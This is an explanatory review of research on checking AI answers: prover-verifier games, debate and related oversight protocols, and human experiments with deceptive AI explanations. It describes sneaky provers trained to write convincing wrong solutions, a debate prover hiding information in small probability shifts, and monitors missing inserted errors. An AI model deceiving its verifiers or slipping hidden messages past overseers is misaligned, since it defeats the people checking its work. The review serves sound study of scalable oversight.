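The contractors could reliably tell the original model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. They also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved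 substantially more problems.

This is good evidence that the training preserved legibility under time pressure, but it provides little evidence about soundness. The incorrect solutions in the test were mistakes by provers attempting to answer correctly, and none came from the sneaky prover. The reported accuracy also doesn't separate how often correct solutions were rejected from how often incorrect ones were accepted.

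People judged the sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot study. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month. They caught a fairly large share of the flaws, but a smaller share in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the design was flawed, because practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the decline, since practice would have raised accuracy.

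If the decline is real, the training made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people as well as small models. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions, so a company that released the helpful prover would also be releasing a model trained to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues think the sneaky solutions could help train models that criticise other models' work.

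The pilot study also included solutions from simpler training, in which the prover had no assigned role and tried only to maximise the verifier's score. The verifiers became harder to fool in some respects, but people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. The pilot had flaws, but this result is still a reason not to assume that solutions suited to a more robust verifier are easier for people to check.

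### The accuracy lost to legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss a legibility tax, a term that follows Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which uses "performance tax" for any drop in performance caused by making a system safer.

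Kirchner and colleagues think this may overstate the tradeoff, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to rewrite the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged. A translator turns the solver's working into a short proof of the same answer, while a sneaky translator, which also receives the correct answer, writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell proofs of correct answers from proofs of incorrect ones. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translator's proof whenever the solver's answer is correct, so the solver's mistakes no longer count as failures of completeness.

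The honest translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the game that Kim and Lee analyse mathematically, it then tries to convince the verifier of a false claim, just as the sneaky translator does. In training, they reversed the reward in these cases, so that a convincing proof of the solver's wrong answer lowered the translator's reward.

They used small open models, Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and tested the results on 1,024 grade-school problems.

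| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator thus preserved the solver's accuracy almost exactly, as expected, since its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, as it did on 99.8% of the test problems. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of "faithful", since a translation could replace every step of the solver's reasoning and still qualify.

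The 22.3% figure is also a confounded measure of the legibility tax. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, which used different models and a different learning method from those of Kirchner and colleagues. Training stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. The prover also had to write its finished proof with no separate working beforehand, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of the low accuracy.

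Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check, which is the more important question. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, and they print some samples. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the honest translation states that yesterday's number was 42, calculates today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation takes the same two steps and gives the answer as 126.

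The two proofs therefore contain the same calculations and differ essentially only in their last number. To prefer the honest proof, a verifier must already know that the question calls for a sum, because the proof no longer shows it. One sample can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a shorter proof may be harder to check.

### How well weaker models can follow stronger ones

Most reasoning models have not been trained in a prover-verifier game. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful such models' written reasoning is to weaker models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They left out proprietary models because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning.

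Their main measure, transfer utility, uses problems that all the strong models solved. A weak model receives the first few per cent of a strong model's reasoning and tries to finish the problem. The researchers repeat this with longer portions and average the weak model's accuracy over all of them. Suppose a weak model gets 20% of problems right with a quarter of the reasoning, 40% with half, 60% with three quarters and 80% with all of it. The transfer utility over these four portions would be 50%.

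GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models at 81%, ranked eleventh for transfer utility. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility. The rank correlation was −0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it barely changed after the researchers adjusted for text length. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 also did well on both. A capable model's reasoning therefore doesn't have to be hard for weaker models to use. However, both models wrote long, repetitive texts, which people may find tiring to read.

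A text could also score well by revealing the answer early. The ranking changed little when Roytburg and colleagues recalculated it using only the portions before the correct answer first appeared. They also measured how evenly the weak model's first correct answers were spread over the text. Models with high transfer utility tended to do worse on this measure.

Helping a weak model finish a problem is different from helping it catch a mistake, so a further experiment used weak models as monitors to judge whether complete reasoning texts were correct. Some incorrect texts contained natural mistakes. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and adjusted the rest to match. The researchers measured the monitors' precision, the share of flagged texts that were wrong, and their recall, the share of wrong texts that they flagged. False alarms lower precision and correspond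 to completeness errors, while missed mistakes lower recall and correspond to soundness errors.

On mathematics, monitors had higher precision and recall on texts from models with high transfer utility. When the small model Phi-3-Mini monitored texts with inserted errors, the rank correlation with transfer utility was 0.90 for precision and 0.62 for recall. On the logic puzzles, the correlation with precision was 0.82, but there was no clear relationship with recall, so more legible reasoning led to fewer false alarms without clearly helping the monitor catch more errors. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after adjusting for length, probably because the monitors lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning.

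Tests with inserted errors can also overstate how well the monitor performs. Its combined score for precision and recall on GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics fell from 0.83 with inserted errors to 0.47 with natural ones, although the natural errors came from harder problems. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.80.

None of the 12 models was trying to fool the monitors, and no people took part. The correlations don't establish that making a model's reasoning more useful to weak models would make its errors easier to catch. Ordinary training may do little to encourage such reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models, which score outputs and can guide a language model's training, and found that among correct solutions the scores had almost no relationship to transfer utility.

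### A correct answer with unknown origins

If a verifier trained in these games accepts a solution, that is evidence that the final answer is correct. The strength of the evidence depends on the attacks the verifier has faced and on how often the prover is right. Acceptance is not evidence of how the prover found the answer, because neither the rewards nor the tests compare the written solution with the prover's internal computation.

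Kirchner and colleagues themselves distinguish explainability, which is an account of the model's reasoning, from legibility, which only lets a reader check the solution. They argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. That is reasonable for a calculation that anyone can check, but less so for the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

Training for legibility could even make the reasoning text less informative about the model. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for how it reads may encourage a model to hide its intentions. A separate translator keeps that pressure off the solver's own text, but readers then see an argument written after the solver had settled on its answer, as in the library problem, where the solver had reached 168 before the translator began.

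## Proof protocols for answers too large to check directly

Kirchner and colleagues could test the soundness of their verifiers but not prove it, because the verifiers were trained. People can prove the soundness of a verifier they write by hand, and then only the prover needs training.

### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is right. The algorithm accepts a wrong answer from any prover with probability at most s, even if the prover has read the algorithm's code.

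The algorithm is also complete, meaning that an honest prover could convince it of every correct answer, but a trained model only approximates that prover. Amit and colleagues therefore measure the model's verifiability, which is the probability that the algorithm accepts the model's answer to a randomly drawn question. A model with verifiability β answers at least a fraction β − s of questions correctly.

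They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of whole numbers called Bézout coefficients. For 84 and 30, the greatest common divisor is 6, and the coefficients −1 and 3 work because (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. Checking that 6 divides both numbers completes the proof.

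A wrong answer always fails at least one of these checks, so the soundness error is exactly zero. The answer 12 has coefficients, −2 and 6, but does not divide 30. The answer 3 divides both numbers but has no coefficients, because every sum of multiples of the two numbers is a multiple of 6.

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters in three ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate proofs that the verifier accepts. The second added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own proofs and learns only from the accepted ones. The third used imitation alone, but the training examples also included the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding the coefficients.

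| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

An accepted answer is certain to be correct in every row, but the share of rejected answers that are wrong varies. The model that only imitated proofs failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, and about 3% of those were wrong. With intermediate steps, the model failed to prove 4% of its answers, and about a third of those were wrong.

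Reinforcement learning also needed four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for imitation, and it can't start from a model that never produces an acceptable proof. Each skill requires its own model and its own verifier. The coefficients prove that 6 is the right answer, but they don't show how the network found it.

### Two provers and one disputed step

Nobody can write an algorithm to verify judgments such as "this clause is unclear" or "this study has a serious flaw". Theorists model such judgments as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The main theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover do not hold when a computation uses an oracle. Adding a second prover with the opposite goal avoids this problem.

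In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question before a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In theory, with perfect play, a verifier with limited time can use this debate to answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier who judges a single argument can answer only questions in NP. They also had two programs compete to convince a classifier that sees only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

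*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives exact protocols. In the simplest, the provers repeatedly halve the disputed part of a computation. Suppose a contract has eight clauses and passes if at most two are faulty. The computation uses a person's judgment of each clause in order and keeps a running total of the faulty ones. Clauses 2, 5 and 7 are faulty, so the totals should be 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the contract should fail. Prover A falsely claims the final total is 2, and prover B disputes this.

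1. A has to give the total after clause 4 and says 1. This is correct, so B disputes the second half.
2. A has to give the total after clause 6 and says 2. This is also correct, so B disputes clauses 7 and 8.
3. A has to give the total after clause 7. If A said 3, the total would have to fall at clause 8, which is impossible. A says 2, and B disputes clause 7.
4. The verifier asks a person about clause 7. The clause is faulty, so the total should have risen to 3, and A loses.

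A could have lied earlier, but at least one half would still have contained an error, which B could have found by running the computation itself. If A's original claim is true, A can give the correct totals and win no matter which one B disputes. The verifier needs one human judgment instead of eight. With a million clauses, the debate would take about 20 rounds and still need only one human judgment.

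An honest A therefore wins with every true claim against any opponent, and an honest B defeats every false claim. But this soundness is weaker than the self-proving models' soundness, because it depends on B. If B is incompetent or cooperates with A, the false total is accepted.

In the original proposal, an honest prover might have needed an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocols so that an honest prover does little more work than the computation itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In a second, shorter version, the verifier can cross-examine the provers by questioning separate copies of each that cannot communicate with one another. Prover A writes out all the totals at once, prover B points to an incorrect one, and the verifier reads only the few lines needed to check it.

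People don't always agree, so a further protocol treats human answers as random. Suppose A is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to exclude a study as flawed. A states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 3/4. If B objects, the verifier asks a number of people, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. An honest A with a true claim then wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest A with a false claim wins at most 40%. Taking the majority result of about 100 debates would reduce both kinds of error to about 2%.

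The number of people needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it does grow with the square of K, a limit on how sensitive the result is to the human answers. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the result must shift by less than K points. The constants are also large. Even if K were 1, the verifier would need about 20 million judgments to settle one disputed step, by the protocol's formula. A tighter analysis might show that far fewer are enough, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

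These judgments are for training. Once the system is in use, the two models still debate, but no person takes part. Users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw, so soundness depends in practice on how well B has learned to find flaws and whether it still reports them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

B could win the debate about the contract because it could count the faulty clauses itself. But some arguments contain a false step that nobody can locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

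Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, but A claims that it is prime. A splits the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. B can quickly establish that the number is not prime, with tests that don't require finding a factor. To find the false claim, however, B would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. B can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

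The verifier can't accept B's word that there is a flaw somewhere. If the number were prime, A could make the same 1,000 claims, all of them true, and a dishonest B could make the same objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols avoid the problem by covering only computations that an honest prover can carry out in full. Their work leaves open whether debate can cover other computations and still give the honest side an efficient strategy.

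In prover-estimator debate, B assigns each subclaim a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. A then picks a subclaim on which it thinks B's estimate is wrong, and the debate continues there. In the example, B can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which is consistent with one claim being false and doesn't require B to know which one. If A can't tell either, it has no way to pick a claim on which B is badly wrong.

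*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises the protocol's own conditions. B must respond to A's strategy as well as possible. A's claim must have a proof that breaks down into subclaims simple enough for the oracle to check. The breakdown must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. The argument from 1,000 ranges isn't stable, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% is enough to change the conclusion from prime to composite. An honest prover who used this argument for a prime number would therefore not be guaranteed to win and would need a different argument.

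Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on questions about long passages of text. Both players started from the same one-billion-parameter model. Two larger commercial models, asked several times, judged the simplest subclaims by majority vote. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to those judgments, and the prover learned by reinforcement learning to find the estimator's mistakes.

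Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a model with three billion parameters, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50%. A model with eight billion parameters did no better after four days of training.

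Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work for ideal players don't necessarily work for models that learn by gradual adjustment. They attribute this to the structure of the game and not merely to the size of the models, but their evidence for that explanation is weak. All their models were small, and they list model size and shallow debates among the likely causes. Their abstract describes the players as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed during training, so it can't have learned to exploit much. They also never tested an obfuscated argument, and they say their results do not refute the protocol. The study does show that a well-designed reward is not enough to produce the calibrated estimator and coherent subclaims that the theory requires.

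Similar assumptions matter in Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an outline of how a company might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. The argument needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

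The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. Guan and Hou's models already failed to meet the first.

### Correct verdicts with a hidden message

Even a debate that always ends in the correct verdict leaves the provers some freedom, just as the bank could choose which of several true reasons to give for a loan. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a prover can use this freedom to influence what else the verifier learns.

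Holland and colleagues study the protocol in which A states probabilities. The verifier tolerates small inaccuracies, up to 1/600 when K = 1. If the true probability is 0.75, A can therefore report 0.751 or 0.749 with little risk of losing. Suppose A shifts its report slightly up in every round if some unrelated fact is true, and slightly down if it is false. Each report is accurate enough and the verdict remains correct, but the transcript carries information about the unrelated fact. They show that this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It also grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the information to a quarter.

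A partial remedy is to have the opposing prover also check for small errors that persist over several rounds. This limits how far A can shift its reports but gives the verifier more work, and the transcript may still carry hidden information.

Their result concerns information in the transcript, whether or not the verifier notices it. They also worry about provers that choose which true arguments to present, how to frame them and in what order. This is a more familiar way to mislead people, but the mathematics applies to it only by analogy. Still, the example shows that completeness and soundness restrict only the verdict. A company that used a debate to approve a contract would have no guarantee about what else its reviewers came to believe during the debate.

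### Doing without the second prover

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which argues truthfully. Irving and colleagues themselves noted that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting.

As Chen and colleagues explain, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that a single prover can't replace the pair for every computation when the computation may consult any oracle. Suppose the question is whether a contract has an odd number of faulty clauses. One false answer about a clause reverses the result. A verifier who checks only a few clauses will probably miss it, but in a debate, B would point to it.

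Chen and colleagues therefore add conditions. In their first setting the computation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if someone changes up to a share ε of the oracle's answers. To support a false result, a prover then has to falsify more than that share, which makes spot checks effective. If ε is 1%, checking 300 answers at random finds at least one false answer more than 95% of the time, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million.

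The prover must not be able to adjust its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check. This is especially hard to ensure if later questions depend on earlier answers. In one protocol, the prover first sends checksums, which are short summaries calculated from all its answers. It then has to prove that the answers it reveals fit both the checksums and the computation.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment, since a result that depends on every answer being right would mean little. They suggest asking several people each question to make a computation more robust. That works for an overall rating, but less well for a contract that one bad clause can ruin. Suppose such a contract has 10,000 clauses, and five people judge each one. Changing three of the 50,000 answers is enough to make the majority approve a bad clause. The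 verifier would have to check more than 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of the three, which is more work than having one person judge every clause.

In the second setting the computation need not be robust, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at at most ten points, so a false polynomial gives wrong answers almost everywhere, and a random check is likely to expose it. The verifier needs only one query to the oracle, although the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. A standard construction can put a database into this form, but human judgment has no such structure.

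### Rewinding the prover

The operator of an AI model can return it to an earlier state, which no one can do with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in place of checksums. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks about one answer, restores the saved state and asks about another. The restored prover has no record of the first question, so it can't adapt its second reply to that question.

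The protocol applies to robust computations. An honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one gets a false result accepted with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power it has. Repeating the protocol reduces this probability. Apart from one preparatory step for each computation, the verifier's work depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, but hardly on the length of the computation.

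Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle, like the one in the experiment by Irving and colleagues. They set the soundness error to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The verifier typically made about 76 queries, even for a computation that would otherwise have needed 67 million. The verifier became faster than running the computation directly when the computation needed about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time.

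The guarantee holds only if the prover can store nothing outside the state that the verifier restores. A model running in a sealed virtual machine may meet this condition, but an agent that can write to a shared file or send messages does not. This condition is easier to check than an opponent's truthfulness, but it rules out many of the ways people use AI agents.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another method that doesn't need an opponent. The person or database that serves as the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. The prover can't forge the signatures, so it can prove that it used genuine answers, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. Soundness again holds only against provers with limited computing power, and it depends on the signer keeping the signing key secret. A database can sign its answers with little computation.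 If the oracle is a human expert, however, the expert has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, so the method saves the verifier's time but not the expert's. In a debate, the provers predict most of the expert's answers instead.

### Verifiers that learn a protocol

*Neural Interactive Proofs* compares several of these designs with neural networks as both prover and verifier. Its theoretical comparison includes the following, where MA is a version of NP whose verifier uses randomness, and NEXP contains problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

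| Design | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can cover in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | One message from the prover | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, opposed | One message from a prover | MA |
| Debate | 2, opposed | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with separate questioning | 2, with the same goal | Many rounds | NEXP |

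Debate and the neural interactive proof with one prover cover the same complexity class, but only the result for debate still holds when the computation queries an oracle.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* proves that a protocol of this kind is sound and complete exactly when the players are close to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. Reaching that equilibrium requires minimising the worst error on any input, but ordinary training minimises the average error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular trained verifier is sound.

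In one experiment, GPT-4o generated arguments about whether a short program met its specification, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier, deciding whether it did. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, every protocol was at least modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The two neural interactive proof protocols improved accuracy the most, by about 11%.

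The comparison partly reflects a problem in training. The verifier that worked alone had learned to reject too many programs because it trained only on its own correct decisions. When the researchers sometimes replaced its decision with the right one during training, it became much more accurate. They also measured how often the verifier was wrong about the same program in all ten attempts, which is closer to soundness than average accuracy is. Correcting decisions during training reduced these failures for every design, and debate did particularly well. The paper still warns against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

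### A computation to check and people to trust

The soundness proofs for these protocols all start from a claim written as a computation. This is easy for a greatest common divisor. For the review of research on caffeine, someone has to write down how to search for studies, which ones to exclude and how to combine the results. A model can propose this plan, but it then has to justify each step in a way that a person could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI systems may reach conclusions that can't be supported by any argument short enough for people to check, and their theorems don't cover those conclusions.

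A protocol that uses human judgment also assumes that judgment is correct. Allowing for random answers accounts for disagreement between people, but not for mistakes that most people share. If nine out of ten people overlook a dangerous clause, an honest A should report a 90% chance that a person would approve it. B would lose the debate by objecting, even though B is right about the clause. Soundness here means only that the result agrees with what people would say at each step.

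A robust computation can tolerate human errors on a small share of the questions, but not a mistake that people make consistently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. They also note that their provers must predict human answers very accurately, which real models may not be able to do. Irving and colleagues recognised from the start that the success of debate depends partly on facts about people that researchers can't derive from theory, so researchers have also run debates with human judges.

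## When a person is the verifier

A person who judges explanations has a completeness error and a soundness error, like any other verifier. The test that gave contractors 45 seconds per solution did not measure the two errors separately, but several other experiments did. Most of them show that people are much better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

### Explanations that are wrong by accident

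Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers whether short factual claims were true (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to try to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, or a paragraph by ChatGPT with a verdict and reasons.

Without help, participants were right about 59% of the claims. The explanations raised this to 74% and the Wikipedia paragraphs to 73%, but the explanations were faster to use, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half. Accuracy with the explanations depended on whether ChatGPT's verdict was correct. When it was, people who read the explanation were right 87% of the time. When it was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. Since each claim was either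 true or false, anyone who misjudged a claim that ChatGPT also got wrong had accepted its verdict. People who read the explanations therefore rejected 13% of correct verdicts (the completeness error) and accepted 65% of wrong ones (the soundness error).

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the full set of claims. At that base rate, the verdicts participants accepted were correct about 83% of the time, so their scrutiny added little. Someone who copied every verdict without reading the explanation would have been right more often than the participants.

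Participants who rejected a wrong verdict had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Si and colleagues also tried showing participants two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. This cut participants' error rate from 65% to 44% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but raised it from 13% to 27% where the single explanation had been right. ChatGPT could invent support for either side. To defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth.

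### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-3 to write deliberately deceptive explanations. They recruited 1,192 people, about half of whom judged news headlines and the rest trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict on each, and could then change the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations.

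On the headlines, deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, and they suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional. A simpler possible reason is that an honest explanation has less room to change a rating that is already close to the truth. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

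Comparing explanations with bare verdicts avoids this problem, because the verdicts were wrong in both cases. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Deceptive explanations were less effective when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. For example, one false headline was about the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a bus tour for a different campaign, which would not have made the headline true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with logically invalid explanations than with valid ones. One sentence in the paper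 describes this as an increase, but the coefficient is negative and the section heading reports a decrease. The difference was not significant for true headlines.

Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. The trivia results need more caution because at least one item is mislabeled. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

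*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with newer models. In these experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The truth had no consistent advantage, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theory produced more large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for it.

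People's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it is helping them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people answers to questions about a text, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked its explanations better tended to do worse. Scores were highest with the heat maps that were rated lowest for helpfulness and trust, though performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation.

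### One adviser or two opponents

Researchers who study debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge knows this is possible.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited 19 people, most from a university debating team. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Advisers and debaters had the full story and could show the judge short quotations from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as advisers and debaters. To make the models more persuasive, the researchers had each one write 16 versions of an argument and used the version that another model rated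 most convincing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease.

| Advisers and task | Correct adviser rejected | Wrong adviser accepted | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories | about 12% | 40% | 74% | 84% |
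| GPT-4, stories | 26% | 13% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, stories | – | – | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 16% | 63% | 60% | 70% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures for human advisers if half of them were honest. The error rates for GPT-4o combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge.)

In a debate, a human judge who sides with the wrong debater accepts a false answer and rejects a true one, so there is only one error rate.

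GPT-4's low soundness error probably reflects a weak prover rather than careful judges. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could often tell when it was defending one. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. A more persuasive model is better at defending wrong answers, but in a debate the honest side also becomes more persuasive.

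In 52% of the wrong judgments with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, which contributed to 46% of the errors.

In the story experiments, software also marked quotations that matched the text for the judges. Khan and colleagues warn that without these marks, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Part of the soundness in these experiments therefore came from an automatic check.

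The COVID-19 experiment shows how much a single adviser can influence people. Participants began with the right answer about 61% of the time. They were right 84% of the time after talking to a correct adviser and 37% of the time after talking to an incorrect one. Debate did better than a single adviser by 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant.

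Debate's advantage also depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. An AI model in ordinary use may be right far more than half the time. If the error rates in the COVID-19 experiment stayed the same, a single adviser who was right about 70% of the time would leave people as accurate as a debate did, though this would not be very reassuring if the adviser could choose when to lie.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

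Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help them verify the answer. Fok and Weld look for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They collected 29 results from earlier studies:

- In 21, the explanation did not allow people to verify the answer, and there was no complementary performance. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced a prediction.
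- In five, the explanation allowed verification, and the team did better than either party.
- In three, the team did better although the explanation did not allow verification. Showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation worked too.

One of the five successes involved mazes. If an AI answers that a maze has a solution and highlights the path, a person can check the path much faster than they could solve the maze. This is like checking a certificate for a problem in NP. But a path can't verify the answer that a maze has no solution, since one path hitting a wall doesn't rule out others.

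Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They expect that highlighting one path would not help the reader verify the AI's answer, but that highlighting the shortest path to each exit would. This is plausible if the AI is honest, but a dishonest AI could draw a detour to the nearest exit so that another exit looks nearer. The reader would have to search for a shorter path to notice. An explanation that makes honest answers easy to confirm is therefore not necessarily sound, because the reader may still accept a false answer.

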